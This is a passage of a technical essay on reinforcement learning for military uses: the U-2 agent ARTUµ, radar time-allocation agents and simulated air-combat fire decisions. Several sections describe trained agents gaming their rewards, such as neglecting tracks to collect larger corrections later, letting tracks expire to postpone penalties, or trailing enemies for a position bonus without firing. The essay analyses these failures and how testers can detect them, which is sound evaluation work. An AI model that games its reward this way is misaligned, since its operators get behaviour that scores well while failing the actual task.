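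Booz Allen describes ARTUµ's two practice games only as "sensor-sharing and control games". One may have been a simplified introduction to the other, or they may have covered different parts of the mission. It is also unclear who shared the sensor. The lab could have used a simple program in place of the pilot during training, or "sharing" may only have meant dividing the radar's time between two tasks. In the second case, ARTUµ would not have practiced with a partner before people joined the tests.

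Roper said the retraining took under five weeks. This is believable for a simple game. DeepMind trained its agent for each Atari game in 12 hours on 40 of Google's specialized AI chips. The U-2 lab's hardware is unknown, but building the games, connecting the software to the aircraft and getting approvals may well have taken longer than the learning.

### Half a million or a million

The U.S. Air Force said ARTUµ learned from "over a half-million computer simulated training iterations". Roper's article credits it with a million simulated missions, and Aviation Week reported his figure as more than a million over several weeks. He seems to have given the magazine that number within days of the flight, so extra training after the announcement probably doesn't explain the gap. Defense One called the Air Force's iterations "simulations", and element14 did the same with Roper's missions, which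 made the mismatch look worse by putting both figures in the same unit.

There are several ways to fit the numbers together:

- An iteration might be one update of the networks, which isn't the same as one mission. The MuZero paper counts updates and games separately.
- ARTUµ might have played about half a million missions in each of its two games.
- Roper might have included practice by earlier versions that the lab discarded.
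- The Air Force might just have been cautious, since a million is indeed "over a half-million".

Any of these would do, and no published detail favors one over the others. The counts cannot be reconciled without more information.

Even an exact count of missions would be a poor measure of the agent's experience, because nobody has said how long a simulated mission lasted. A million missions in five weeks is one every three seconds, day and night. If each had lasted two and a half hours, as Breaking Defense reported the real flight did, ARTUµ would have accumulated about 285 years of flying. So the lab must have kept the missions short, run many at once or used a simulator much faster than real time. A simulator that computes every radar echo would probably need a great many computers to keep up that pace. I can only guess that the lab used a more abstract game, in which a search succeeds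 with some set probability.

### The price of an aircraft

Roper said the agent was rewarded for finding enemy targets and penalized for missing them or, worse, losing the aircraft. He did not give values for the rewards or penalties.

Consider an invented example. One more search of the ground finds a launcher with probability 0.10, for a reward of 1. While the radar points down, a fighter may approach unnoticed, which adds 0.002 to the chance that the enemy shoots down the U-2, for a penalty of *L*. The search changes the expected return by

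$$0.10\times 1-0.002\times L$$

This is positive only if *L* is below 50. At *L* = 10 the search has a value of 0.08, and at *L* = 100 its value is −0.10. More training doesn't change this threshold, so whoever sets *L* decides how the mission weighs finding launchers against losing the aircraft. A perfectly trained agent makes every such search if *L* is 49 and none if *L* is 51. Over 40 searches, the agent with *L* at 49 finds just under four launchers on average and has a 7.7 percent risk of losing the aircraft.

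The other penalty on Roper's list, which Kahn leaves out of his summary of the scoring, is for missed targets. It also changes the trade-off. If the agent loses 1 point for each launcher it fails to find, finding one improves its score by 2, because it earns a point and avoids losing another. The threshold for *L* then doubles to 100. Adding this penalty to make the agent more thorough also makes it more likely to risk the pilot, unless the designer raises *L* too.

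A shootdown also loses the agent the points it would have earned later. If *L* is 45 and the agent expects to earn another 10 points from a richer area ahead, the total loss from a shootdown is 55. The search above then has an expected loss of 0.11 and a gain of 0.10, so the agent skips it. Near the end of the mission, when a shootdown would lose only the aircraft, the agent would accept the same risk.

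Small risks like these help explain why training takes so many missions. If the chance of a shootdown is 1.0 percent with one choice and 1.2 percent with the other, the agent needs roughly 20,000 trials of each to distinguish the difference from chance. A realistic mission contains many such choices.

### A lesson about air defenses

Roper wrote that ARTUµ had to learn "even basic tactics no human would try". In his example, it at first expected enemy air defenses to shoot down enemy aircraft as well, learned that they don't, and repeated the process.

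He didn't explain how this affected the agent's behavior. An agent with that expectation might keep the radar searching the ground while a fighter approached, relying on the nearest missile battery to deal with it. If the lab kept MuZero's basic design, the expectation would have existed only as value estimates that were too high for situations with a fighter near a battery. Each time the fighter survived and destroyed the U-2, the actual return would have fallen short of the estimate, and training would have lowered the estimate. The developers presumably inferred the mistake from the agent's behavior.

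A human pilot would already know this or could learn it from one sentence in a briefing. The agent had to lose repeatedly to learn it, which did no harm in a simulator. But the simulator also determined which answer was right. Real air defenses do sometimes hit their own side, as American Patriot batteries did during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the simulated batteries never made that mistake, ARTUµ learned a rule that has exceptions in real combat.

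### An enemy that did not learn

Self-play is easy to set up in chess because both players have the same kinds of moves and the same goal, so one network can play either side. In reconnaissance, the U-2 tries to find launchers and the enemy tries to stop it. Roper explained that the enemy therefore needed its own algorithm, trained on its own rewards and penalties, and that the lab had no such "enemy Artuµ" for the first flight. The "dynamic computer algorithm" that the Air Force named as the opponent probably reacted to events according to fixed rules.

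An agent trained against a fixed opponent can score better in tests than one trained against an opponent that also learns, yet be easier to beat. Suppose an enemy hides a launcher in one of two valleys, and the agent has time to image only one. If the enemy uses the eastern valley 70 percent of the time, the agent learns to always look there and succeeds in 70 percent of missions. If the enemy notices and moves every launcher west, the success rate drops to zero. Training against an opponent that also learns would push the agent toward choosing a valley at random. It would then succeed only half the time, but no enemy could make it do worse.

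ARTUµ could have done well by learning its opponent's habits. As far as anyone has reported, it never faced an enemy, in training or in flight, that studied its search pattern, set out decoys or changed tactics halfway through. Roper knew this was a weakness and called modern AI fragile, Janes reported.

Roper's answer was a second agent, which he called C2-B5 or Cetuµ. The lab was to train it in electronic warfare, which includes detecting, jamming and deceiving radars and radios. The two agents would train against each other over millions of runs, with ARTUµ sensing and Cetuµ jamming, so each improvement by one would make the other's task harder. For instance, ARTUµ might have had to learn to judge whether an empty image meant an empty valley or successful jamming, and whether a second look was worth the time. The Air Force also wanted to use the jamming skills itself, and Roper wrote that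 ARTUµ's next assignment would include electronic warfare.

A learning opponent would have exposed weaknesses that a fixed one misses, but only those the simulator could represent. If the simulator had no inflatable decoys, for example, neither agent would discover them. The Air Force does not appear to have announced that the lab finished the jamming agent.

### What nobody published

A comparison with the MuZero paper gives an idea of how much is missing from the public record of ARTUµ.

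| Detail | MuZero on Atari | ARTUµ |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Last 32 screens and actions | Unpublished |
| Actions | Up to 18 joystick commands | Radar control; exact commands unpublished |
| Network | 16 residual blocks (groups of layers) in the dynamics function | Unpublished |
| Simulator | Standard Atari emulator | Two games, both unpublished |
| Reward | The game's score | Targets found or missed and aircraft lost; values unpublished |
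| Discount factor | 0.997 | Unpublished |
| Passes per decision | 50 | Unpublished |
| Experience | 20 billion frames per game | Half a million "iterations" or a million "missions" |
| Test results | Average score over 1,000 episodes of each game | Unpublished |

DeepMind also varied the opening of its Atari tests, starting some episodes after a random delay and others from positions that human players had reached, to check that the agent had not merely memorized a winning sequence. A comparable test for ARTUµ would measure its success rate on simulated missions it had not trained on, against enemies that behaved differently. The lab may have run such tests. The Air Force has good reasons to keep its radar modes and its model of the enemy secret, but it could publish a success rate without revealing much about either.

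## Learning to divide a radar's time

The Air Force never published how ARTUµ divided its radar's time, but other researchers have described similar agents in much more detail. *Quality of service based radar resource management using deep reinforcement learning* (2020) came out two months before the U-2 flight, and later studies describe their simulators and rewards and report their scores. The agents in these studies choose where the sensor points, unlike agents that fly an aircraft using whatever data the sensors supply.

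An older radar turns its whole antenna to move the beam. An electronically steered radar has many small antennas and moves the beam almost instantly by changing the delays between their signals. It can therefore pause a search for a few hundredths of a second to update the track of a known aircraft. Engineers usually write rules for dividing the radar's time between searching and tracking. According to *Fast Resource Management Algorithm for Passive Surveillance Systems* (2025), radar scheduling mostly relies on simple methods such as priority queues, and many of the more elaborate algorithms deal only with tracking known targets.

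### Ten seconds of radar time

Suppose a radar works in ten-second cycles. A full search of its sector takes 6 seconds, and each track update takes 0.05 seconds. The 4 seconds left after the search allow 80 updates. If the radar updates every track once every *T* seconds, each track needs 10/*T* updates per cycle, so the number of tracks that fit is

$$n=\frac{80}{10/T}=8T$$

If the radar updates each track every second, it has room for 8 tracks. It can fit 20 only by updating each one every 2.5 seconds. Updating all 20 every second would take the full ten seconds and leave no time to search.

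Longer gaps between updates make a track less accurate. If a target starts accelerating at 4 m/s² just after an update, it is 2 meters from its predicted position after one second, 12.5 meters after 2.5 seconds and 200 meters after ten. The radar could check some aircraft more often than others, for example by using half of its 80 updates to check four nearby aircraft every second and the other half to check the remaining 16 every four seconds.

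Distant targets also need longer looks. Lu, Gursoy and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management*, model the strength of an echo relative to the noise (the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR) as

$$\text{SNR}=\text{SNR}_0\,\frac{\tau}{\tau_0}\left(\frac{r}{r_0}\right)^{-4}$$

where τ is the time the beam spends on the target, *r* is the distance, and the zeros mark reference values. At twice the distance, the radar needs 16 times as long to get an equally good measurement, or 0.8 seconds instead of 0.05. Updating one such track every 2.5 seconds would take 3.2 of the 4 seconds available for tracking. So the agent has to decide how accurate each track needs to be, as well as which track comes next.

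### A state that nobody sees

To treat this as a decision problem, a designer has to define a state, a set of actions and a reward. The state is the true position and motion of every aircraft in the area, including those the radar hasn't found. An action is a direction to point the beam and perhaps how long to hold it there. The agent receives only noisy echoes from wherever the beam last pointed, so it can't observe the full state, which makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP).

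*POMDP-Driven Cognitive Massive MIMO Radar* (2024) defines such a process by two sets of probabilities. One, written 𝒫, gives the chance that the state changes from *s* to *s*′ after action *a*. The other, Ω, gives the chance of observing *o* once the state is *s*′. The agent keeps a belief state *b*, which is a probability for each possible state, and revises it after every look:

$$b'(s')\;\propto\;\Omega^{a}_{s',o}\sum_{s}\mathcal{P}^{a}_{s,s'}\,b(s)$$

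The sum predicts where things have moved, and Ω corrects the prediction using the observation. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a sector contains an unseen aircraft, and a look would detect it 70 percent of the time. If the look finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.06/0.86, or about 7 percent. It rises again while the beam is elsewhere, because an aircraft may have entered.

A short-sighted agent tends to search too little. Updating a known track brings a small, nearly certain gain now, while a search usually finds nothing, and when it does find something, most of the benefit comes later. *GOSPA-Driven Non-Myopic Multi-Sensor Management with Multi-Bernoulli Filtering* (2025) distinguishes myopic sensor management, which picks the action with the best immediate result, from planning that counts later effects.

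A full belief state for 20 aircraft is far too large to compute, so designers give the agent a summary from conventional tracking software. Ewers, Gibbs and Anderson (2025) explain in *Stone Soup Multi-Target Tracking Feature Extraction For Autonomous Search And Track* that raw echoes are unsuitable because they are noisy, don't show which measurements belong to the same aircraft, and cover only the part of the sky in the beam. The tracker sorts measurements into tracks and predicts each track forward until the radar returns to it.

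### Paying for reduced uncertainty

A reward for each aircraft found would say nothing about how well the radar follows it. Many designers therefore reward the agent for reducing uncertainty. A tracker attaches a variance to each estimate, which is the square of its typical error. If a track has variance *P* along one direction and the radar takes a measurement with variance *R*, the best combined estimate has variance *PR*/(*P* + *R*), so the variance falls by

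$$P-\frac{PR}{P+R}=\frac{P^{2}}{P+R}$$

If a measurement has a typical error of 50 meters, *R* is 2,500. Measuring a neglected track with an error of 100 meters then reduces its variance by 8,000, while measuring a fresh track with an error of 30 meters reduces its variance by only 238. An agent with this reward would value measuring the neglected track 34 times as highly.

Another possible reward is the drop in entropy, a measure from information theory that equals ½ ln(1 + *P*/*R*) for this kind of estimate. Under this reward, the neglected track is worth 0.80 and the fresh one 0.15, a ratio of about five. Both rewards rank the tracks in the same order, but the first gives an agent a much stronger incentive to look at its least certain track, which may be something unimportant, such as a distant airliner.

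*Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (2026) uses a reward of the second kind. Its agent picks one sensor at a time to follow a ship and earns reward according to how much information the measurement provided. In simulation, it tracked the ship almost as well as a system with every sensor on. It also avoided having to calculate the expected information from every option before each choice, which is slow.

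In Lu and colleagues' model of target motion, random acceleration adds a total of 40 m² of variance over ten one-second gaps between updates, but 40,000 m² over one ten-second gap. An agent rewarded only for the drop in variance at each update could therefore collect more reward by neglecting a track and then correcting it than by keeping it accurate throughout. Lu and colleagues avoid this by penalizing the agent for the variance that remains in every time slot.

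### A simulated fighter radar

In *Multi-Target Radar Search and Track Using Sequence-Capable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ewers, Cormack and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to point a fighter's radar. They worked at the University of Glasgow and Leonardo, which makes such radars. The simulated radar has a field of view 9 degrees across and searches a region 120 degrees wide and high. Every 50 milliseconds, the agent chooses where to point the radar from a grid of overlapping directions. Its inputs are a list of tracked targets, with the position, velocity and uncertainty of each, and an image showing how recently the radar covered each part of the region.

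The reward has two parts. One penalizes the agent for pointing the radar where it has recently looked. The other rewards the agent for reducing the uncertainty of tracks that the radar has just detected. The printed formula reverses the sign of this second part, which is probably a misprint, since the text describes a reduction and the best agent achieved one. The second part comes close to allowing the loophole described above, because the agent loses little reward when a track's uncertainty grows while the radar is pointed elsewhere.

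Ewers and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps so that one bad batch of experience can't ruin it. They first taught the networks to imitate random pointing, which is a passable way to search, and then trained them for up to ten million steps. They compared three network designs with three simple policies over 100 simulations. One simple policy pointed in a fixed direction, one pointed at random, and one scanned the region line by line.

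The best network used attention, which lets it weigh the tracks against one another. Its mean track uncertainty was 391, against 574 for the line-by-line scan, 948 for random pointing and 2,630 for the fixed direction. The other two networks scored 727 and 765, worse than the scan. The scan also searched better than any network, with an average search penalty of 0.05 against about 0.13.

The winning margin is uncertain. The 391 had a spread of 443, and the 574 had a spread of 425. If these are standard deviations across the 100 runs, the gap is about three standard errors, which is fairly convincing. But the companion paper by Ewers and colleagues gives 462, with a spread of 574, for the design that got 391 here, which reduces the gap to about 1.6 standard errors. It is also unclear how the agent would compare with a competent rule, because none of the three simple policies deliberately returns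 to a known target. The scenario is also easy, because every target is present from the start and the radar platform doesn't move.

### Against a rule that also tracks

*Adaptive Radar Illuminations with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ekelund Karlsson and Sandelius, 2023), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology written with the Swedish radar maker Saab, provides a fairer comparison. It simulated an airborne surveillance radar that covers 150 degrees out to 450 kilometers, with about 30 aircraft in the area. Each look takes 12, 21 or 39 milliseconds. Doppler processing hides any aircraft moving toward or away from the radar at less than 15 meters per second.

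At each step, the agent either continues the search or updates one of up to 50 tracks. A new track starts as a "candidate", becomes "tentative" after two more detections and "confirmed" after another two. The reward is the change in a score that rises with the number of tracks and their level. The radar drops a track after 30 seconds without a detection, or after too many looks that fail to detect the target.

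If any track has gone more than 15 seconds without a detection, the rule-based opponent updates the one that has gone longest without one, skipping those the radar probably can't see. Otherwise it searches. Over ten runs of 1,500 seconds, the agent (again trained with PPO) averaged 156.6 points, compared with 145.9 for the rule and 84.9 for a radar that only searched.

The agent beat the rule by 7 percent, and nearly all of that advantage seems to have come from looking at new tracks again right away. The two policies held about the same number of tracks, but the agent confirmed new ones sooner, which raised its score. The rule waited 15 seconds before looking again at any track, new or old. An engineer could add a line to the rule to revisit new tracks immediately, which might close much of the gap without any training.

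In another experiment in the thesis, an agent that knew only which tracks existed, not their age or position, still did much better than an untrained network. It had learned to spend 49 percent of its time searching and 51 percent tracking, a split that all the successful agents shared. Much of the skill therefore lies in finding the right split, which an engineer can also do by trying a few values.

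The agent's advantage over the rule shrank when the simulator became more realistic. Ekelund Karlsson and Sandelius required several detections before a new track could start, delayed the tracker by 400 milliseconds and made 1 percent of looks produce a false detection. With all three changes, a newly trained agent performed on par with the rule. They had not tuned the agent or the rule for these conditions, so better tuning might restore the agent's lead. The agent in an earlier thesis, which used a more realistic version of the simulator, also failed to beat the rule.

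### Putting a price on time

Neither of these agents had an explicit limit on the time spent tracking. Lu and colleagues add one by charging for it. Their agent divides each 2.5-second slot among as many as five tracks, and whatever remains goes to scanning for new targets. Its reward is

$$r_t=-\sum_{n}w_n c_n-\beta N_{\text{miss}}-\lambda_t\left(\sum_n\frac{\tau_n}{T_0}-\Theta\right)$$

Here *c*ₙ is the position variance of track *n*, *w*ₙ is its priority, *N*_miss is the number of targets the radar isn't tracking, and β is the penalty for each one. In the last term, τₙ is the time spent on track *n*, *T*₀ is the length of the slot, and Θ is the share of it allowed for tracking. The multiplier λ rises when the agent exceeds that share and falls when it uses less, so the agent learns to stay near the limit.

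Lu and colleagues set β at 30,000, so missing a target is penalized as heavily as a typical error of 122 meters in each of two directions on a track of ordinary priority. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2025) instead looks for Pareto-optimal allocations, in which neither tracking nor scanning can improve without harming the other, but someone still has to choose one of these allocations.

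The comparison included a rule that divides tracking time in proportion to distance and an optimizer that finds the best division for each time slot. The scores below are in thousands and exclude the penalty on time, and lower is better.

| Test in Lu and colleagues | Learned policy | Distance rule | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal priorities | 19.0 | 19.4 | 18.2 |
| Higher priority near the radar or a protected site | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.9 |
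| Maneuvering target | 8.1 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Unannounced interference | 51.1 | 55.9 | 50.5 |

The distance rule nearly matches the learned policy in the first test and slightly beats it in the third. It falls about 10 percent behind when distance is no longer a good indicator of which track needs attention. The optimizer performs best in three of the four tests, but it needs the noise and motion statistics in advance. *Learning-Based Resource Management in Integrated Sensing and Communication Systems* (2025) makes the same criticism of older planning methods, which may struggle when conditions change quickly.

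The learned policy was best at picking up new targets. With equal priorities, it took 6 seconds on average to start a track, compared with 14.7 for the distance rule and 20.3 for the optimizer. The other two methods reserved a fixed share of time for scanning whenever they had a target to track, while the learned policy scanned more when tracking was easy. It also took 1.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 5.4 for the optimizer, though either would be fast enough for a 2.5-second slot.

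These results come from conditions very different from air combat. In the main test, the targets moved at 0.5 to 2 meters per second, no faster than a brisk walk, and Lu and colleagues leave clutter and jamming to future work.

### How a good score can hide a bad policy

An agent can neglect part of the sky and still score well on average, especially if targets rarely come from there. The Chalmers agent undervalued searching when searches took longer. Its discount factor of 0.92 per second is a likely reason, since a reward 30 seconds away counts for only 8 percent of its value. An agent may also be unable to choose a target, as in *VISTA* (2026), a design for assigning sensors to objects in orbit, where each sensor chooses from a limited list of candidates. To catch neglect, testers should record the longest time each sector goes without a look and how long new targets at each direction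 and distance remain undetected.

Ewers and colleagues used GOSPA, a measure that adds up position errors, missed targets and false tracks. The radar that stared in one direction scored unexpectedly well because it had few tracks, and so few that could be wrong. The separate count of missed targets is more informative, since a combined score can conceal the problem.

Agents can also give up tracks to protect their reward. Some of the Chalmers agents stopped looking at a track when one more miss would have deleted it, apparently to postpone the penalty. Suppose a track is worth 10 points, a look has a 50 percent chance of success, and the track will otherwise expire in 12 seconds. Looking now has an expected loss of 5 points. If future losses are discounted by a factor of 0.92 per second, letting the track expire has a discounted loss of 10 × 0.92¹², or 3.7 points, so the agent doesn't look,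 although a look would save the track half the time. Testers can detect this behavior by counting lost tracks whose targets were still in range, sorting them by cause, and scoring the policy again without the discount.

Training may also leave out how real targets behave. In the Chalmers simulator, aircraft turn at random and at no more than about 1 degree per second. A fighter pilot can turn much faster, and can fly across the beam on purpose to enter the radar's blind zone. Roughly half of the simulated radar's missing tracks were lost in that zone, even though its targets entered it only by chance. In *An Index Policy Based on Sarsa and Q-learning*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2024) study "smart" targets that are more likely to maneuver when a radar actively tracks them. An agent that has never met such a target can't learn that looking at it once may make the next look harder.

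Testers can run the policy on movements it never trained on and see whether its score falls further than the rule's. They should also check whether the true position lies within the tracker's stated margin of error, because after an unexpected turn a tracker can report a small margin around the wrong position. A reward for low uncertainty doesn't penalize that. *Reinforcement Learning Trained Observer Control for Bearings-Only Tracking* (Ristic and Arulampalam, 2026) adds a term for this failure to the reward of an agent that steers a moving observer. The observer measures only the direction to its target. Over 5,000 simulated episodes, the agent matched an information-based method on average error and cut the worst error nearly tenfold.

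Decoys take up radar time that could go to real targets. If an enemy adds 12 convincing decoys to 8 real aircraft in the ten-second example, the interval between updates grows from 1 second to 2.5 seconds, even though the radar still sees every real target. Jamming could also exploit the policy learned by Lu and colleagues' agent, which gave a track more time when interference made it noisier. That response is sensible in bad weather, but it lets a jammer draw the radar away from its search. Useful measurements are the share of radar time spent on false targets and the number of real tracks lost for each decoy added. The Chalmers simulator generated false detections at random, so it could not test the effects of deliberate deception.

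### When a rule is enough

A simple rule does about as well as a learned policy when one easily measured quantity, such as distance or time since the last update, is a good guide to what needs attention. This is the case for a radar with few targets, equal priorities and a steady workload. Ewers and colleagues mention an earlier learned sensor manager, built with the same tracking software as theirs, that also only matched traditional methods. A rule is also easier to inspect, and an engineer can guarantee that it never leaves a sector unsearched for more than, say, 20 seconds.

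Learning seems more worthwhile when priorities and workload keep changing, so that no fixed split between searching and tracking suits the whole mission. Even then, the agent doesn't have to make every decision. The best Chalmers agent never learned to choose the length of each look well, so Ekelund Karlsson and Sandelius used a formula based on the strength of earlier echoes to set it. The agent chose only between searching and updating a particular track.

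## Learning when to shoot in simulated air combat

A track shows a crew where an aircraft is and how it is moving. Before shooting, the crew also has to identify the aircraft as hostile, friendly or neutral. Someone then chooses which hostile aircraft to attack and with what weapon, and decides when to fire. An agent trained in air combat may have learned only one of these steps. Which steps it performs also matters in law, because definitions of an autonomous weapon usually depend on who selects the target.

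### Five steps to a shot

Three recent studies divide the steps differently. In *BVR Sim*, Sun and Tan (2026) present an open-source simulator for combat beyond visual range, where pilots find opponents with sensors rather than by eye. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained teams of fighters for close-range fights with cannon. In *Temporal Action Representation Learning for Tactical Resource Control and Subsequent Maneuver Generation*, Jung, Son and colleagues (2026) trained a single fighter that must ration its missiles and countermeasures.

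| Step | Sun and Tan | Selmonaj and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Simulated radar | Simulator supplies positions | Simulator supplies the position |
| Identifying | Simulator labels each aircraft's team | Simulator separates friend from enemy | Only one other aircraft |
| Choosing a target | Simulator logic | Nearest enemy | Only one other aircraft |
| Choosing a weapon | Simulator logic | Cannon only | Policy |
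| Firing | Policy | Policy | Policy, if the simulator accepts the shot |

All three policies decide when to fire, and one also chooses the weapon, but none identifies aircraft. The policy in BVR Sim, for example, receives a table with one row per aircraft or missile, and each row includes its team. A real crew has to identify aircraft itself, and a mistake can lead it to shoot down an airliner.

### The fire decision in BVR Sim

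Every 0.4 seconds, the standard policy in BVR Sim chooses one of 15 heading changes, one of 15 altitude changes, one of 9 speed changes, and whether to fire. A conventional flight controller, tuned for the type of aircraft, then moves the control surfaces and the throttle.

When the policy decides to fire, the simulator looks for a qualifying tracked target and an available weapon, so the policy chooses neither. This makes little difference with one enemy. In a fight between teams of ten, which the simulator also supports, ordinary program code would select which enemy to shoot at. The simulator's lower-level commands have fields for target and weapon, so a later study could train a policy to make those choices as well.

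Sun and Tan report results from one-against-one fights between a fixed rule-based opponent and policies trained with PPO, the algorithm behind several of the radar agents. One policy was trained only on a simulated F-16, and another on five types of aircraft. Each then flew all five types, for 960 fights per type. The table gives the percentage of fights won by each policy and, for comparison, by a hand-written rule.

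| Aircraft | Policy trained on F-16 | Policy trained on all five | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8 | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| F-15 | 47.4 | 52.9 | 3.8 |
| F/A-18 | 22.0 | 33.5 | 11.4 |
| F-22 | 80.1 | 77.1 | 44.3 |
| F-4N | 32.5 | 47.1 | 8.8 |
| Mean | 47.0 | 55.3 | 20.0 |

Over 960 fights, a rate near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so both policies clearly beat the rule. Sun and Tan don't describe how the rule decides to fire, so it is hard to judge how impressive this is. They also recovered only the totals from an older experiment, so nobody can check how much the results vary between training runs.

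The aircraft matters at least as much as the policy. The rule wins twice as often in an F-22 as the F-16-trained policy does in an F/A-18. The flight controller matters too. When the F-16-trained policy flew the F-22 with a controller still adjusted for an F-16, its win rate fell from 80.1 percent to zero. A win rate therefore measures the combination of policy, controller, aircraft and target-selection code, and is weak evidence of how good the fire decision is. It also does not distinguish losses from draws.

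### Starting with easy fights

An untrained agent that flies and fires at random almost never hits anything, so it has almost no reward to learn from. Curriculum learning addresses this by starting with easy tasks and making them harder as the agent improves. In *Agent Coordination in Air Combat Simulation using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Källström and Heintz used it for a reconnaissance task without shooting. Two agents had to visit three locations by coming within one kilometer of each, earning 50 points per location and losing 1 point per second. A circle with a radius of one kilometer covers 4 percent of a search area with a radius of 5 kilometers, but only 0.25 percent of one with a radius of 20 kilometers. The agents therefore started in the small area, where they could find the locations by chance, and moved to larger areas over 50,000 training episodes.

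Reward shaping instead gives the agent points for progress toward the goal. The attack policy trained by Selmonaj and colleagues earns between 1 and 10 points for destroying an enemy, with the most for an attack from directly behind. It loses 5 points for crashing or being destroyed and 0.1 for each shot. It also earns up to 0.05 points per time step for being in a good position.

The penalty on shots determines how good a chance the agent needs before it fires. If a kill is worth *R* points and a shot succeeds with probability *p*, firing pays when

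$$pR>0.1$$

Ignoring the benefit of waiting for a better shot, the agent should fire whenever its chance of a kill is above 1 percent if the kill is worth 10 points, or above 10 percent if it is worth 1 point. The designers set this threshold, as with the U-2 agent's penalties.

The reward for position can work against the goal. The discount factor is 0.995 per step, so an agent that held a perfect position forever would collect

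$$\frac{0.05}{1-0.995}=10$$

points, exactly as much as for the best possible kill. Such an agent would have almost no reason to fire. In practice the enemy maneuvers and the fight has a time limit, and the trained agents did shoot. Still, a slightly larger bonus might have produced fighters that follow their enemies around without attacking. Källström and Heintz recommend rewarding only the final goal when the aim is to discover new tactics, because shaping can bias the agent away from the best policy.

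A safer kind of shaping rewards only changes. The defend policy earns points when its distance from the enemy grows and loses them when it shrinks. If Φ is the distance divided by the size of the map, the rewards over *T* steps, ignoring the discount, add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

All the intermediate distances cancel, so flying away and coming back earns nothing.

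### Opponents that improve

A curriculum can also make the opponent harder to beat. Selmonaj and colleagues trained their low-level policies in one-against-one fights at four levels. At the first level, the opponent flew between random points, and at the second it pursued the agent and fired at it. The third level was self-play. At the fourth, called league play, the agent fought a randomly chosen policy from the third level in each episode.

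The fourth level addresses a known weakness of self-play. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, in which one side's policy stays fixed while the other learns to beat it, and then they swap. An agent trained this way can become too specialized against its latest opponent and forget how to beat earlier ones. For example, if a turning attack beats a head-on attack, a climbing attack beats a turning one, and a head-on attack beats a climbing one, the two sides can cycle through these attacks forever without improving. Playing against a collection of past versions makes the agent remember how to counter all of them. Some systems pick the hardest past versions more often, because the agent learns little from easy wins.

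League play seems to have helped. In duels between policies from the last two levels, the level-four F-16 attack policy won 64 percent and lost 15 percent. For the A-4, an older and slower aircraft, the figures were 56 and 19 percent. But the level-four policy had also trained longer, and its opponent was one of the policies it had practiced against.

These methods were already in use in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in 2020. Agents from several teams fought one another in simulated F-16s with cannon only, and an agent then beat an Air Force weapons instructor 5–0. Pierron and Lahire (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Combat*, describe the agent of the runner-up, Lockheed Martin, in detail. It had separate aggressive, conservative and position-holding policies, with another policy choosing among them. Its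 curriculum went from scripted opponents to self-play, and training the low-level policies took nearly a month. The Lockheed agent also had complete information about its opponent during training, which no pilot has. The contest was an important demonstration of maneuvering, but it involved no search, no identification and no choice of target. (Flights of the X-62A, a modified F-16, later put learned agents in a real cockpit.)

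### A commander with three behaviors

Selmonaj and colleagues also use one policy to choose among others. A commander policy selects an attack, engage or defend policy for each aircraft, for up to 15 steps at a time. "Engage" means getting into a good position behind the enemy. The selected low-level policy then flies the aircraft and operates the cannon.

All three behaviors can fire, but only the attack policy is rewarded for a kill. The other two incur the penalty for each shot without any direct reward, so training discourages them from shooting. Choosing "attack" therefore works much like giving permission to fire, and the attack policy determines when to shoot. An air battle manager and a pilot can divide the work similarly, with the manager clearing the attack and the pilot firing.

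The commander trained in three-against-three fights and was then tested in 1,000 fights at each of several team sizes. It won 90 percent and lost 7 percent at three against three, and won 83 percent and lost 11 percent at ten against ten. Both sides used the same low-level policies, but the enemy chose among them at random, attacking 70 percent of the time. This isolates the effect of the commander's choices and shows that they beat random ones. However, a random enemy is a weak opponent, because any competent enemy would also choose deliberately. A team that always attacks would be a useful extra baseline. It might do nearly as well as the trained commander, which chose "attack" 72 to 77 percent of the time.

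The baseline in the study was a single network without a commander or separate behaviors. It won no fights and lost 94 to 98 percent. The hierarchy may not explain the whole gap, because the comparison changed several things at once. The low-level policies had each trained for up to 100 hours in total across four levels, while the single network had to fight skilled opponents from the start. Selmonaj and colleagues chose not to test the curriculum and league play separately. The single network probably never won enough to learn anything, and it might have done much better with the same curriculum.

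### Five missiles

The penalty for a cannon shot in that simulator is a tenth of a point, no matter how many the aircraft has already fired. The pilot of a fighter with only a few missiles has to consider what might be needed later.

Suppose a missile fired now has a 30 percent chance of winning the fight. If the pilot waits, there is a 70 percent chance of reaching a better position, where a shot would succeed 60 percent of the time. With one missile, waiting is better, because 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With two, the pilot can fire one now and keep the other, which gives

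$$0.30+0.70\times0.42\approx0.59$$

A penalty for each missile used can make waiting better again. In the example, this happens when the penalty is more than about 0.22 of a win. Whether to shoot thus depends on how many missiles are left, and an agent that doesn't observe that number can't learn the right decision.

The agent that Jung and colleagues trained starts each fight with five missiles, five defensive countermeasures and a gun. Ten times a second, it moves the flight controls and chooses one of these or none. It is rewarded mainly for eliminating the opponent, with additional reward for a good pursuit position and a penalty for every missile or countermeasure used. If it tries to fire when the conditions for a shot are not met, the simulator blocks the request and doesn't deduct a missile. A real crew could waste that missile, so the block removes part of the decision the agent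 is supposed to learn.

The policy has two parts:

$$\pi(a_d,a_c\mid s,q)=\pi_d(a_d\mid s)\,\pi_c(a_c\mid s,a_d,q)$$

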